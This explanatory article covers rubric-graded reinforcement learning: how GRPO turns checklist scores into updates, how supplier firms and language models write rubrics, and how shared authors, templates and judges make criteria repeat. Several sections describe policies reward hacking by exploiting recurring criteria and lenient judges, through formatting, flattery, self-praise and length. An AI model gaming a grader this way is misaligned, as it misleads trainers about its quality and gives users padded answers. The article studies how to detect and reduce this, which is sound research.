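# Shared authors and templates in rubric-graded reinforcement learning

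## How rubric-graded reinforcement learning works

Rubric-graded reinforcement learning trains a language model on tasks that have no answer key. Each task comes with a rubric, a written checklist whose items are called criteria. The model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer, and a second language model, called the judge, marks which criteria the answer meets. The training procedure then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

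A training set can hold tens of thousands of tasks, each with its own rubric, but a policy may learn far fewer distinct lessons from them because many of the rubrics are similar. Contractor firms write many rubrics to common instructions, individual language models generate many more, and the same demands recur: be well organized, cover the expected points, state a caveat. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how a policy could exploit this repetition. If a neat bulleted list at the top is enough to earn "well-organized", a policy can earn that criterion on every prompt, whatever the rest of the answer contains. This is an argument about incentives, and it would take experiments to show whether policies actually behave this way.

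### One training step

A step starts with a prompt, say a medical question. The policy writes several answers to it, with some randomness so that they differ. These answers form a rollout group, often of 16. The judge receives the prompt, one answer and the rubric, and returns a 1 or a 0 for every criterion. A little arithmetic turns the marks into a score:

R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

Here sₖ is the mark on criterion k and wₖ is its weight, so R is the share of the total weight that the answer earned. Dividing by the total weight puts rubrics of seven and twenty criteria on the same scale from 0 to 1.

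Some rubrics also list faults and give them negative weights. For these, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a variant:

R = [ Σ₊ wₖsₖ + Σ₋ |wₖ|(1 − sₖ) ] / Σ |wₖ|

Σ₊ runs over the desired features and Σ₋ over the faults. An answer earns a fault's weight by avoiding the fault, and the score still lies between 0 and 1. (A blank page avoids every fault, so the positive criteria have to do most of the work.)

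What the policy learns from a score depends on the other answers in the group. Much of this work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that first appeared in the DeepSeekMath paper of 2024. GRPO takes the group's mean score μ and standard deviation σ and gives each answer i an advantage:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of answers with a negative one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the advantage depends only on how an answer's score compares with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. A score of 0.9 gives an advantage of zero if all the other answers also scored 0.9. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so the update doesn't distinguish the sentence that earned the points from the sentences around it.

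The example below uses a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis should get in the first four hours. The first three criteria and their weights come from a published rubric for this question. The fourth is a generic criterion added for illustration, and the three answers are invented.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
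| Applies the bicarbonate formula | 5 | met | met | met |
| Explains why only a partial correction comes first | 4 | not met | not met | not met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 5 | met | not met | not met |
| Is well organized | 2 | not met | met | not met |
| Score R | 16 | 10/16 = 0.63 | 7/16 = 0.44 | 5/16 = 0.31 |
| Advantage | | +1.30 | −0.16 | −1.14 |

Answer A has a positive advantage because it gives the right dose. B's advantage is slightly negative, and C's is strongly negative. Deleting the first two rows would change the raw scores but not the advantages. A criterion that all the answers meet, or that none meets, adds the same amount to every score in the group, and GRPO removes that amount when it subtracts the mean. The criterion on explaining partial correction contributes nothing to this update, even though it carries a quarter of the rubric's weight.

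Suppose instead that the question is too hard and answer A also gets the dose wrong. The answers now differ only in that B is well organized, so B's advantage is +1.41 and A and C get −0.71 each. The two-point criterion therefore pushes B up more than the five-point criterion pushed A up before. Dividing by the standard deviation causes this, because when only one criterion separates the answers, its weight cancels out. A trivial criterion then moves the policy as much as a vital one. The textbook notes a related bias on questions with right and wrong answers, where groups with nearly all right or nearly all wrong answers have a small standard deviation and therefore produce large advantages.

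A group of answers that all receive the same score produces no update. In the experiments in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), this almost always happened because every answer had come to satisfy every criterion, rather than because the rubric rejected them all. Once every answer in a group shares a habit that a criterion rewards, that criterion no longer reinforces the habit, but it does not discourage it either.

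Some training methods give more weight to criteria on which a group's answers still differ. One baseline in *RuACT* (2026) multiplies each criterion's weight by 1 + 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that satisfy the criterion. A criterion that half the answers satisfy has its weight multiplied by 1.5, while one that all or none satisfy keeps its original weight.

### Why use a checklist

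In mathematics and programming, a trainer can compare the final answer with a known solution or run the code against tests. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it works well where such checks exist. There are no such tests for medical advice or an explanation of a research area, so the trainer can instead give a judge a rubric that states what a good answer should contain. Without a rubric, a judge asked to rate each answer from 1 to 10 has to decide that for itself.

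*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from the training-data company Scale AI, is the reference case. The researchers assembled about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions with reference answers. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science rubrics, both with access to the reference answers. The instructions specified 7 to 20 criteria per question, and the average was 7.5, close to the minimum. The researchers then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, which wrote 16 answers per prompt for gpt-4o-mini to judge.

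In the best-performing variant, the judge reads the rubric and then gives one overall rating. Compared with training on direct 1-to-10 ratings, this variant scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the gain was up to 7%. The weighted sum described above did less well overall, and Gunjal and colleagues warn that fixed weights can be brittle. The 31% partly reflects how well the policy learned to produce answers that gpt-4o-mini rates highly, because that model graded both the training answers and the HealthBench answers. The GPQA result is less exposed to this problem because the test has correct options.

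A smaller experiment, with 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training, helps show where the gain came from. A policy trained on the judge's direct ratings scored 23.9%. The score rose to 31.7% when the judge was also given a reference answer, and to 35.9% when it used a rubric written from that answer. The reference answer alone accounted for about two thirds of the improvement. Rubrics written without a reference answer reached 32.0%, hardly better than rating against the reference. The checklist format seems to help, but a good part of its value comes from the expert knowledge in it.

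Gunjal and colleagues also tested the extreme case of similar rubrics by training a policy on the same four criteria for every prompt, which asked for answers that were correct, complete, concise and useful. It did worse than the policies trained with prompt-specific rubrics. The researchers attribute this to generic criteria leaving out what a particular question requires and the mistakes people commonly make on it. That is a good reason to avoid wholly generic rubrics, but a policy could do badly because its rubric lacks this information, without exploiting anything.

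Rubrics can also provide a training signal when every attempt in a group receives the same reward for its final answer, since GRPO needs differences in reward to learn from. *ARBOR* (2026) tested this on search agents, models that look things up over many steps before answering. Adding rubric scores created a difference in 32 to 42% of such groups, and it helped most where every attempt had failed.

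By 2026 the method had spread well beyond medicine and science. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces rubrics from their early use in evaluation to their use as rewards, and catalogues training work in creative writing, legal judgment, long research reports, tool use, images and audio. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) tabulates 19 methods, nine of which train with GRPO or an extension of it. It also cites the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 as signs that developers of production models use rubric-like criteria. The DeepSeek-V4 report, for instance, describes rubric-guided training data for tasks that are hard to verify. But developers often document these practices only in part, so outsiders cannot tell how much a commercial model's training depends on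 rubrics or how much those rubrics have in common.

### Reward hacking and the two scores

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without making the improvement that trainers wanted it to track. It can be blatant in programming tasks, as when a model games an explicit rule, but it tends to be subtler with rubrics. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery of the user, self-praise and sheer length among the usual exploits. These also occur in ordinary mediocre writing, so the hacking is hard to spot by reading a few answers.

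Experimenters grade the same answers twice. The proxy score comes from the judge that supplies the training reward. The reference score, called the gold score in some papers, comes from a stronger judge or panel that is not used in training. An overclaim is a criterion that the training judge marks as met and the stronger judge rejects. For their reference score, Mahmoud and colleagues use the unanimous verdict of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Yang and colleagues use a single stronger model from a different family than the training judge.

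The main reason not to train on the better judge is cost. The gold judge that Yang and colleagues use costs about 20 times as much as their training judge, and training requires a verdict on every answer at every step.

The reference score is still only a judgment from other models. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel members against human graders and found macro-F1 scores (an accuracy measure that weights met and unmet criteria equally) of 79.4 to 81.3, which is about how closely human graders agree with one another. A gap between the proxy and reference scores at one point in training may only mean that one judge is stricter, so Yang and colleagues ignore the size of the gap and look at how the scores change during training. If the proxy score keeps rising while the reference score falls, a constant difference in strictness cannot be the reason. They acknowledge that a stronger judge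 could still mislead them if its errors change as the answers change, so they also examine the answers and the criteria that the training judge wrongly credits.

### What two tasks can share

Two tasks can share a rubric author, the wording of their criteria, or the judge that applies those criteria. These kinds of overlap are easy to confuse, and they need different remedies.

A rubric's author may be a person, a firm or a language model. An author's habits can persist even when the wording changes. For example, someone who always wants a warning about side effects may ask for it in many different sentences. Shared wording means that the rubrics for many prompts contain the same sentence, or nearly the same one. Unconnected authors will also produce shared wording if they fill in the same template.

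A judge shared across unrelated rubrics can make the same mistake under all of them. For example, it may accept a passing mention of a topic where the criterion demands a precise claim. Such mistakes are common with cheap judges. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several candidate judges with the majority verdict of their panel. On science questions, 19.8% of GPT-4o-mini's judgments credited a criterion that the panel rejected, compared with 5.5% for GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive judge.

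Mahmoud and colleagues also distinguish bad judges from bad rubrics. If two judges grade the same answers with the same rubrics, any difference in the scores comes from the judges. To test the rubrics, the researchers ask strong judges to compare answers with the rubric and again without it. If the judges prefer the trained policy only when they have the rubric, the likely cause is something the rubric rewards or leaves out.

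Neither test separates the effect of an author's habits from that of a template's wording, though, and those are the two possible causes of look-alike checklists that matter here. In the medical half of *Rubrics as Rewards*, GPT-4o wrote all the rubrics from one set of instructions and gpt-4o-mini judged all the answers, so any bad behavior a policy learned could have come from the author, the instructions or the judge. Gunjal and colleagues separately compared rubrics from six language models, and the resulting policies scored between 31.1% and 34.2% on HealthBench. But each policy trained on the rubrics of a single model, so the comparison ranks the authors without testing whether a mixture of them would have been safer.

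## Who writes rubrics by hand, and to what instructions

Laboratories that want human-written rubrics often order them from a supplier, a company that recruits experts, pays them and checks their work. The experts may never learn who the customer is. In *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, an out-of-work content marketer under the pseudonym Katya describes joining a project at the supplier Mercor. She passed an interview with an AI system, signed a contract, agreed to a background check and installed monitoring software. In the project's Slack channel, several hundred people were writing questions that a user might ask a chatbot. For each question, they wrote an ideal answer and then a detailed list of the criteria that made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed it afterward. Managers referred to the buyer only as "the client". The project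 stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced that it was over.

Her account covers recruitment, drafting and review. Published projects also describe training for rubric authors. Surge AI, another supplier, tests each criterion on a judge model before delivery. Rubrics can become more alike at any of these stages.

### The suppliers

Mercor's size is the easiest to document. It hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Mint carried in January 2026, and the company puts its active workforce at about 30,000 people a week. Its register is far larger. Riley (2026), in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*, gives a network of more than 5 million experts, who write both the tasks and the checks on whether a model completed them. In October 2026 the Turkish news site Bianet put Mercor's annualized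 gross revenue at roughly $2 billion by June, up from $760 million four months earlier. (Gross revenue presumably includes the money that goes straight to contractors.)

Scale AI, which runs the work platform Outlier, and Surge AI, which runs DataAnnotation, are long-standing competitors. Turing sells similar data. Gold's February 2026 CNN report, *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, names two more companies, Handshake and Micro1, and cites an analyst's estimate that the industry is worth at least $17 billion.

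One supplier can serve several laboratories at once. Mercor's clients have included both OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2026, Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds simulated office software for training agents and was already supplying both Mercor and frontier laboratories. Individual authors also move between companies. A lawyer who told the Wall Street Journal about her work for Mercor had also worked for two other AI-training companies.

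It can be hard to tell from a paper that two sets of rubrics share a supplier. Surge AI researchers Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the company's own rubrics and tested it on AdvancedIF, a Meta benchmark that also uses expert rubrics. Their paper, *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, describes AdvancedIF as independently designed, with different rubric authors, but Surge AI says on its website that it helped Meta build the benchmark. Both statements can be true, since a firm can put different people on two projects, but the two sets of rubrics may still follow one firm's guidelines.

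No public data show how much authors or templates overlap within a frontier lab's training set. Contractors on a project like Katya's could not report the overlap, because they don't know whose model they are training.

### Courses, rules and examples

Mercor runs an optional, self-guided course on rubric writing, the *Rubric Academy Fellowship*, which takes three to five hours and pays $50 to $150 on completion. It teaches how prompts set context, how to describe a "golden response", and how evaluators usually structure criteria and scores. Mercor stresses that the course gives background and does not tell experts how to do their work.

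That wording may have a legal reason. Bianet reports that Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to a $12.5 million settlement over claims that included misclassifying workers as contractors, and a company that dictates how people work may find it harder to argue that they are independent. Whatever the reason, everyone who takes the course gets the same description of a good answer and a good rubric.

Other notices suggest firmer guidance on actual projects. FindMyRemote's *Rubric Evaluation Specialist*, a repost of a Mercor job advertisement, is for people who have already done rubric work at Mercor and who apply guidelines consistently. Mercor's *AI Rater Guidelines Writer (Linguist / Instructional Designer)* is a closed listing for someone to write such guidelines, so experts who never meet may still write from the same document.

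The guidelines themselves are mostly private, but research datasets give a fair idea of them. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, describe two human-written datasets from Scale AI. One has 1,500 training prompts on general topics, with about 10 criteria each. The other has 1,864 in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics, with 18 each. The authors of both followed the same rules:

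- Criteria are *atomic*: each tests one thing.
- They are *objective*, so that different graders should reach the same verdict.
- They are *self-contained*, so that the judge needs nothing beyond the criterion and the answer.
- They are *mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive*: they don't overlap, and together they cover everything a good answer needs.

These rules mostly restrict the form of a criterion, but they probably influence its content too. An author who must cover everything a good answer needs, in separate items that a judge can verify, will tend to list points the answer should mention. This produces many presence-based criteria, which an answer meets by including something.

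In an example from Rezaei and colleagues, the rubric for a chemistry question about testing for carbon dioxide awards nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer gets the same nine points whether or not it adds an irrelevant remark about solubility. The researchers observe that rubrics written in advance generally describe what a good answer has more than they describe faults. They don't test whether the writing rules cause this, and experts might write the same way without those rules.

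Guidelines also differ on whether writers see model answers first and how finely they split criteria. Under the *RubricBench* (2026) guidelines, writers produce two to ten yes-or-no items, each with exactly one constraint, without seeing any answers, so that a particular answer can't influence the rubric. Surge's writers first read several model answers and restate in their own words what the user wants and why. Mehta and colleagues warn against taking atomicity literally. They aim for the smallest unit that still means something, because finer splitting can reward answers that are confidently wrong but resemble the right one. So two suppliers could both call their criteria atomic and produce rather different rubrics.

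Worked examples may influence rubric authors more than rules do, because they show what the project will accept and are safe to copy. The six experts who wrote the training rubrics for *ARISE-RL* (2026), a project on travel planning and research agents, received a handbook with examples of how to use the scoring scale and how to write criteria about tool calls. The benchmark project *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) trained its rubric authors with a video, a quiz with a 90% pass mark, practice examples and two 45-minute sessions. Someone could measure the effect of examples by giving two groups of authors different ones and comparing their rubrics.

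### Reviewers

Reviewers see the work of many authors, so one reviewer's preferences can spread through a whole project. For *ProfBench* (2025), a set of long professional tasks such as consulting reports, a supplier recruited 38 experts to write 80 tasks. A reviewer had to approve each expert's prompt, then the rubric, then the marked answers. Reviewers at various stages marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement. At Surge, a second expert reviews each rubric, and a senior reviewer settles disagreements. Gold reports that Mercor's authors consult other experts in their field before writing a rubric.

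Some projects use a language model to enforce the rules. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), a model checked every expert-written criterion for faults such as ambiguity or testing two things at once. An expert then decided whether to keep the criterion, rewrite it, split it, merge it with others or delete it. A second person ran the model again and dealt with any remaining flags. A rubric usually needed two or three rounds. The experts made the decisions, but the same model's flags determined which criteria they reviewed. Merging is somewhat suspect here because it replaces several parallel statements with one general claim, and general claims are easier to reuse on other tasks.

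Working conditions can push in the same direction. A contractor called Victoria told Bianet that rubrics on her project changed constantly and that colleagues feared dismissal over one poorly rated task. People in that position have good reason to repeat whatever a reviewer last accepted. (The changes might also make January's rubrics differ from March's, which would add some variety, though hardly by design.)

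### Testing each criterion on a judge

Surge tests each criterion on a judge model before delivery. The criterion's author grades a reference answer by hand, and the judge grades the same answer. If the verdicts differ, the author works out whether the wording is ambiguous and revises it. The author then edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes, for example from met to not met, and checks that the judge's verdict changes too.

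The edited answer in the second half of the test exposes a judge that marks everything as met. The first half can miss this failure because such a judge agrees with the author whenever the reference answer meets the criterion.

In an example from Mehta and colleagues, a criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge objected to the words "his heart". The author then specified poetic alliteration, the repetition of initial consonants on stressed syllables, and the judge agreed with the author in both directions. In this case the test improved the criterion's meaning as well as its reliability. Another rule from the same process, to write the correct answer into any factual criterion, also seems plainly good, since the judge can then check the fact without recalling it.

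But the test may also favor features that are easy to check. Suppose an author wants an answer to weigh two options fairly. A judge may struggle to grade fairness, and the author may struggle to remove it with a small edit. The criterion "Names a drawback of each option" is much more likely to pass. Surge recommends roughly this substitution when a criterion is too broad to grade reliably, advising writers to break it into concrete, checkable parts.

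Splitting a criterion can also change how much it counts. In the training run that Mehta and colleagues report on Surge's instruction-following data, the reward is the fraction of criteria met. If one criterion in a ten-criterion rubric is split into three, that requirement's share of the reward rises from 10% (1/10) to 25% (3/12), even if nobody decided that it matters more.

It isn't clear how large this effect is. Surge labels each criterion as objective or subjective, so the process doesn't exclude subjective ones. A carefully split criterion may also keep most of its original meaning. Counting presence-based criteria before and after testing would help settle the question.

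The test also applies to one criterion at a time, so it can't detect repetition across rubrics. If a thousand rubrics all asked for a summary at the top, every one of those criteria would pass, because a judge can easily tell whether a summary is there. Surge AI recognizes a version of this problem in its own data. The tasks it sets aside to test a trained model share "the same authors, task templates, and an LLM judge" with the training tasks, so good scores on them can't rule out that the model has learned to exploit all three.

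### HealthBench and measured reuse

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) is a well-documented case of experts writing rubrics at scale. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compares HealthBench with its own medical benchmark, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench, with a median of 11 per conversation. That averages about 185 criteria per physician, so each physician's habits could recur across many criteria.

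Physicians wrote most of HealthBench's criteria for a single conversation each. The benchmark also has 34 consensus criteria, which apply to many conversations and cover matters such as referring emergencies to urgent care, asking for missing context and hedging appropriately. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that the 34 have only 30 distinct wordings.

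*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench rubrics to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with search results. Those rubrics contained 35,028 conversation-specific criteria and 6,152 uses of the 34 consensus criteria. The consensus criteria made up about 15% of the total, or a little under two per conversation, and each appeared about 180 times on average.

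Rubrics also overlap where criteria ask for the same thing in different words. For one analysis, the researchers removed the consensus criterion on emergency referral and every accuracy or completeness criterion about seeking care, which they identified by phrases such as "see a doctor" and "call 911". This left 247 cases, about 7%, with no accuracy or completeness criteria, because all those criteria had concerned referral. Doctors have sound reasons to ask for referral and might well do so without a template, but a policy trained on these rubrics would still be graded repeatedly on the same requirement.

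Zheng and colleagues counted how often criteria repeat in ClinConsensus, for which 141 physicians produced 2,500 Chinese-language cases with exactly 30 criteria each. Of the 75,000 criteria, roughly 42% appear in a single case and about 40% appear in more than 20. Much of this repetition was deliberate. The project has a bank of 73 consensus criteria on matters such as safety and communication, and simpler cases received proportionally more of the common ones.

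Requiring exactly 30 criteria per rubric may have added to the repetition. Thirty was a sensible standard, since most cases in a pilot needed between 28 and 32. But someone writing a rubric for an unusually simple case still had to reach 30, and could use the common criteria to do so.

The HealthBench and ClinConsensus figures aren't strictly comparable, since HealthBench's counts uses of an official list and ClinConsensus's counts any criterion that recurs. Both figures come from benchmarks, and a laboratory's training rubrics could repeat criteria more or less often than either benchmark does.

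### The case for common rules

Suppliers have good reasons to standardize. If one author writes "explains the risks well" and another writes "states that the drug can cause liver damage", a judge will apply the second far more consistently. An inconsistent judge gives a policy random rewards or, worse, rewards it can exploit. Snorkel AI, another data company, says that agreement between model judges and human reviewers rose by 30 to 50% in some projects after it refined the rubrics. This is a vendor's claim about selected projects, but an improvement is believable. ProfBench's reviewers found fault with two in five criteria, even though people with doctorates, MBAs or equivalent experience had written them. A shared criterion can also simply be correct. An answer about crushing chest pain should mention emergency care, so a rubric should include that even if other rubrics do too.

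Clearer wording can prevent only some of the disagreement between graders, though. Physicians who graded answers against HealthBench's consensus criteria disagreed with one another in 22.5% of cases. Borgohain and Mariathas found that knowing which criterion the physicians were applying explained only 3.6 to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest depended on the particular conversation and answer. Criteria with more judgment-laden language did produce more disagreement, but a model that included this feature along with criterion and answer length explained only about 1% of the variation. Physicians had already agreed on the consensus criteria, so these results don't show how much graders would disagree when using carelessly written ones. I think the first revision of a rubric probably improves agreement much more than the fifth.

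### Contractors who use language models

All of this assumes that the people paid to write the rubrics do so themselves, though a contractor short of time can easily ask a chatbot for a first draft. Buyers have reason to care who writes them. Mehta and colleagues cite a RubricBench result in which human-written and model-written rubrics differed in accuracy by roughly 27 points with the same judge.

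There is little direct evidence that people hired to write rubrics use AI to do it. A Mercor spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal, in the article that Mint carried, that some contractors had been caught using AI to critique AI output, and that time-tracking software helps prevent this. Those critiques may or may not have involved writing rubrics, and the article gives no number. *ProfBench* banned language models at every stage, but such a ban is hard to enforce on people who work remotely.

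Other projects openly use models to write rubrics. For *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark built from Chinese online medical consultations, a model drafts each rubric from the doctor's original reply. Physicians then point out missing criteria, wrong weights and clinical oversights, and remove criteria that follow the original reply too closely. A second model-based agent makes the revisions, and the process repeats until the physicians approve the rubric.

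A buyer can at least account for that arrangement. Undisclosed chatbot use is more troublesome, because the supplier's records would still list hundreds of separate authors. If many of them had asked the same chatbot for a draft and changed a few words, their rubrics could be as similar as if one person had written them.

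## Why rubrics written by one language model repeat themselves

In many training sets, including those in *Rubrics as Rewards*, language models rather than contractors write every criterion. A model that writes thousands of rubrics gets the same instructions and has the same tendencies each time. It also writes each rubric without access to the earlier ones, so it can't detect that it has already used a criterion 500 times.

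Rubrics can repeat themselves in two ways. One rubric may ask for the same thing twice, which gives that requirement extra weight on a single question. Or the rubrics for many questions may all ask for the same thing, which makes it a shared criterion. A dataset can have a lot of one kind of repetition and very little of the other. A reader can spot the first kind by reading a single rubric, but has to compare many rubrics to find the second.

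### How RubricHub builds a rubric

*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of about 110,000 questions with rubrics, all built automatically. Medicine and science each account for 27% of the questions, and the rest cover instruction following, writing and general chat. The medical and writing rubrics average more than 30 criteria each.

In the first step, a model receives the question, a reference answer and a fixed set of twelve design rules. It returns 3 to 25 criteria, each with a short title, a description and a weight from 0 to 10. Li and colleagues include the reference answer because rubrics written from the question alone tend to be generic or fail to match what answers contain.

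The design rules pull in two directions. Rule six says "Do not produce generic, reusable criteria." The five rules after it ask for things that a great many questions could use: clarification when details are missing, clear structure on complex tasks, concrete detail, cautions on risky topics, and balance when the answer recommends something. Most of these rules come with a condition, and a careful human author would often want the same things. But the dataset has roughly 30,000 medical questions, and a model that reads a reminder about cautions before each one will presumably ask for a caution in most of them. The prompt also shows five sample criteria to illustrate the format. One requires a concise, clear answer and another forbids contradictions, so both would fit almost any question. (The prompt does tell the model not to copy them.)

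The reference answer can also introduce repetition. If it contains safety notes or formatting that the question never requested, the rubric-writing model's instructions require it to write criteria enforcing them. If one model wrote the reference answers to thousands of questions and ended most of them with a disclaimer, most of the rubrics would require a disclaimer, even if a different model wrote the criteria.

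In the second step, several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, write candidate rubrics for the same question, and another prompt merges them. It combines two criteria only if their meaning is identical. If one is more general than the other, or they use different thresholds, both stay. A merged criterion keeps the higher of the two weights.

The third step makes the rubric harder. The pipeline picks two answers that scored well, and a model looks for differences between them that the existing criteria miss. The model then writes stricter criteria, ideally ones that the better answer meets and the other fails. For example, if the rubric already checks that some code is correct, the model might add a criterion about handling an edge case efficiently. The pipeline keeps the old criteria alongside the new ones.

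Li and colleagues use this step to get criteria that some strong models fail, so that training still has differences to learn from. But the instructions also require concrete yes-or-no checks, and give following a format exactly as an example. Such checks are easy to write about presentation. In the published samples, a medical rubric about a discolored foot requires warnings in a numbered list with bold headings, and a rubric about drawing cards from a pile requires the same for reasoning steps, though neither user had asked for a list.

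### What using several models changes

In the foot question, a patient who recently had ankle surgery asks why the foot turns red when it touches the floor. The rubric has 30 criteria. Criterion 1 requires the answer to explain that circulatory changes after surgery and gravity-dependent blood flow are the likely cause. Criterion 18 requires nearly the same explanation in more technical terms. Criteria 9 and 24 both require a list of warning signs, and criteria 11 and 23 both require an explanation of how physical therapy will help.

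These three pairs account for 50 of the rubric's 228 points, or 22%. The two criteria on warning signs are worth 19 points, about 8% of the total. If the merging step had dropped criterion 24, warning signs would have been worth 10 of 219 points, or under 5%. The overlap nearly doubles the reward for listing warning signs, much as splitting a criterion can.

The order of the criteria suggests that two models independently produced the same points. The first 17 read like one complete rubric, the next eight start again from the beginning, and the last five look like the harder additions. The merging rules would then have kept both versions of a point because the wording or detail differed.

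Using several models adds criteria that a single model would miss. Li and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics from successive versions of the pipeline. With rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote directly, the trained policy scored 60.9 on HealthBench. Adding the design rules and reference answers raised the score to 63.8, merging several models' criteria raised it to 65.0, and adding the harder criteria raised it to 66.2. The 1.2-point gain from merging is a modest improvement in the policy's answers, and it doesn't show whether the rubrics became more or less alike.

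Merging makes each rubric broader, but it may not reduce repetition across prompts. If the same models contribute to every question, a pattern peculiar to GPT-5.1 can still appear in every rubric, and the conservative merging rules will rarely remove it. Assigning each question to one model at random would make each rubric narrower, but it would limit any one model's quirks to a fraction of the questions.

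### Counting near-duplicates across cases

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *InfiMed-ORBIT*, provide the most direct measurement of repetition across prompts. They trained a small model for medical consultations and had DeepSeek-R1 write a rubric for each consultation. Their main method gives DeepSeek-R1 related human-written rubrics before it writes, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. They also had it write rubrics without them.

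The retrieved material comes from about 4,000 HealthBench cases, excluding the hardest 1,000, which serve as the test. An embedding model turns each case and each criterion into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For a new consultation, the system finds the ten closest cases and keeps the full rubrics of the top three. It separately finds the 50 closest individual criteria, and a second model narrows these down to 15. All of this goes into DeepSeek-R1's prompt, with instructions to extract the principles and write new criteria without copying.

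To measure repetition, Wang and colleagues used word-Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Dropping common words such as "the" and "of" reduces the criterion "Asks about the duration of symptoms" to *asks, duration, symptoms* and "Asks about the severity of symptoms" to *asks, severity, symptoms*. They share two of the four distinct words, so J = 0.5. Wang and colleagues average this with the same calculation for pairs of neighboring words. The first criterion has *asks duration* and *duration symptoms*, and the second has *asks severity* and *severity symptoms*. They share no pairs, so the second value is 0 and the final similarity is 0.25.

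The researchers took about 2,400 criteria from each method, spread over 200 cases. For each criterion, they found the closest match in any other case and recorded the similarity. The approximate counts in the table are calculated from the percentages.

| Closest match in another case | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 6.38% (about 153) | 1.29% (about 31) | 5 |
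| Above 0.7 | 2.45% (about 59) | 0.25% (about 6) | 10 |
| Above 0.85 | 1.29% (about 31) | 0.08% (about 2) | 16 |

Wang and colleagues call matches above 0.85 near-duplicates. Without retrieval, some criteria recurred word for word in many cases, including ones that begin "Uses clear and concise language" and "Asks about the duration of symptoms".

The 16-fold difference is the most striking in the table but the least reliable, because it rests on about two criteria in the retrieval group. Those two could be each other's closest match, and one more such pair would halve the ratio to about eight. The tenfold difference at 0.7 compares about 59 criteria with six, and the fivefold difference at 0.5 is based on even larger counts. Retrieval clearly reduces repeated wording, though the exact factor is uncertain.

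The rates look low at first. Even without retrieval, nearly 99% of the criteria had no near-duplicate in another case. In ClinConsensus, whose physicians drew on a bank of common criteria, only about 42% of the criteria appeared in just one case. A language model working alone may therefore repeat its wording much less than people with a template do.

But the percentage of near-duplicates depends heavily on sample size, because a criterion has many more possible matches among ClinConsensus's 2,500 cases than among 200. The smallest training set in *InfiMed-ORBIT* has 2,082 consultations and about 25,000 criteria. The percentage would probably be higher in a set of that size than in a sample of 200, perhaps much higher.

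The measure also misses many similarities in meaning because it compares only words. Adding "throughout" to the end of "Uses clear and concise language" lowers the similarity to about 0.78, which is below the near-duplicate threshold. The two RubricHub criteria that require numbered lists with bold headings score about 0.14, excluding the examples in parentheses, and share three of 14 distinct content words. Yet a policy could satisfy both with the same formatting habit. Word-Jaccard similarity therefore gives a minimum for how much the rubrics have in common.

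### Why retrieved material helps

The simplest explanation is that retrieval gives the model different material each time. The instructions used with retrieval require every rubric to cover communication, which they describe partly as clarity and conciseness. A model with little other material can meet that requirement by asking for clear and concise language. Three retrieved rubrics from similar cases might show it that an anxious parent needs a particular explanation, or that a certain piece of jargon will confuse people.

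The criteria written without retrieval also used a less varied vocabulary. Wang and colleagues calculated a type-token ratio (distinct words divided by total words) of 0.107 with retrieval and 0.070 without, a drop of 35%. Some of that drop reflects length, since longer texts reuse more words and the criteria averaged 15.2 words without retrieval and 12.9 with it. But multiplying the ratios by the approximate word counts gives about 3,300 distinct words with retrieval and 2,550 without, so the vocabulary was still about a quarter smaller.

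Repetition within each rubric was a different story. No two criteria in the same case exceeded a similarity of 0.85 under either method, and the average similarity between criteria in a case was about 0.01 for both. DeepSeek-R1 writes a case's criteria in one go, so it can see what it has already asked for and avoid saying it again. It starts afresh on the next case. The overlaps in RubricHub's foot rubric fit the same explanation, because there separate models apparently wrote criteria without seeing one another's work. (They would also escape a word count, since the wording differs.)

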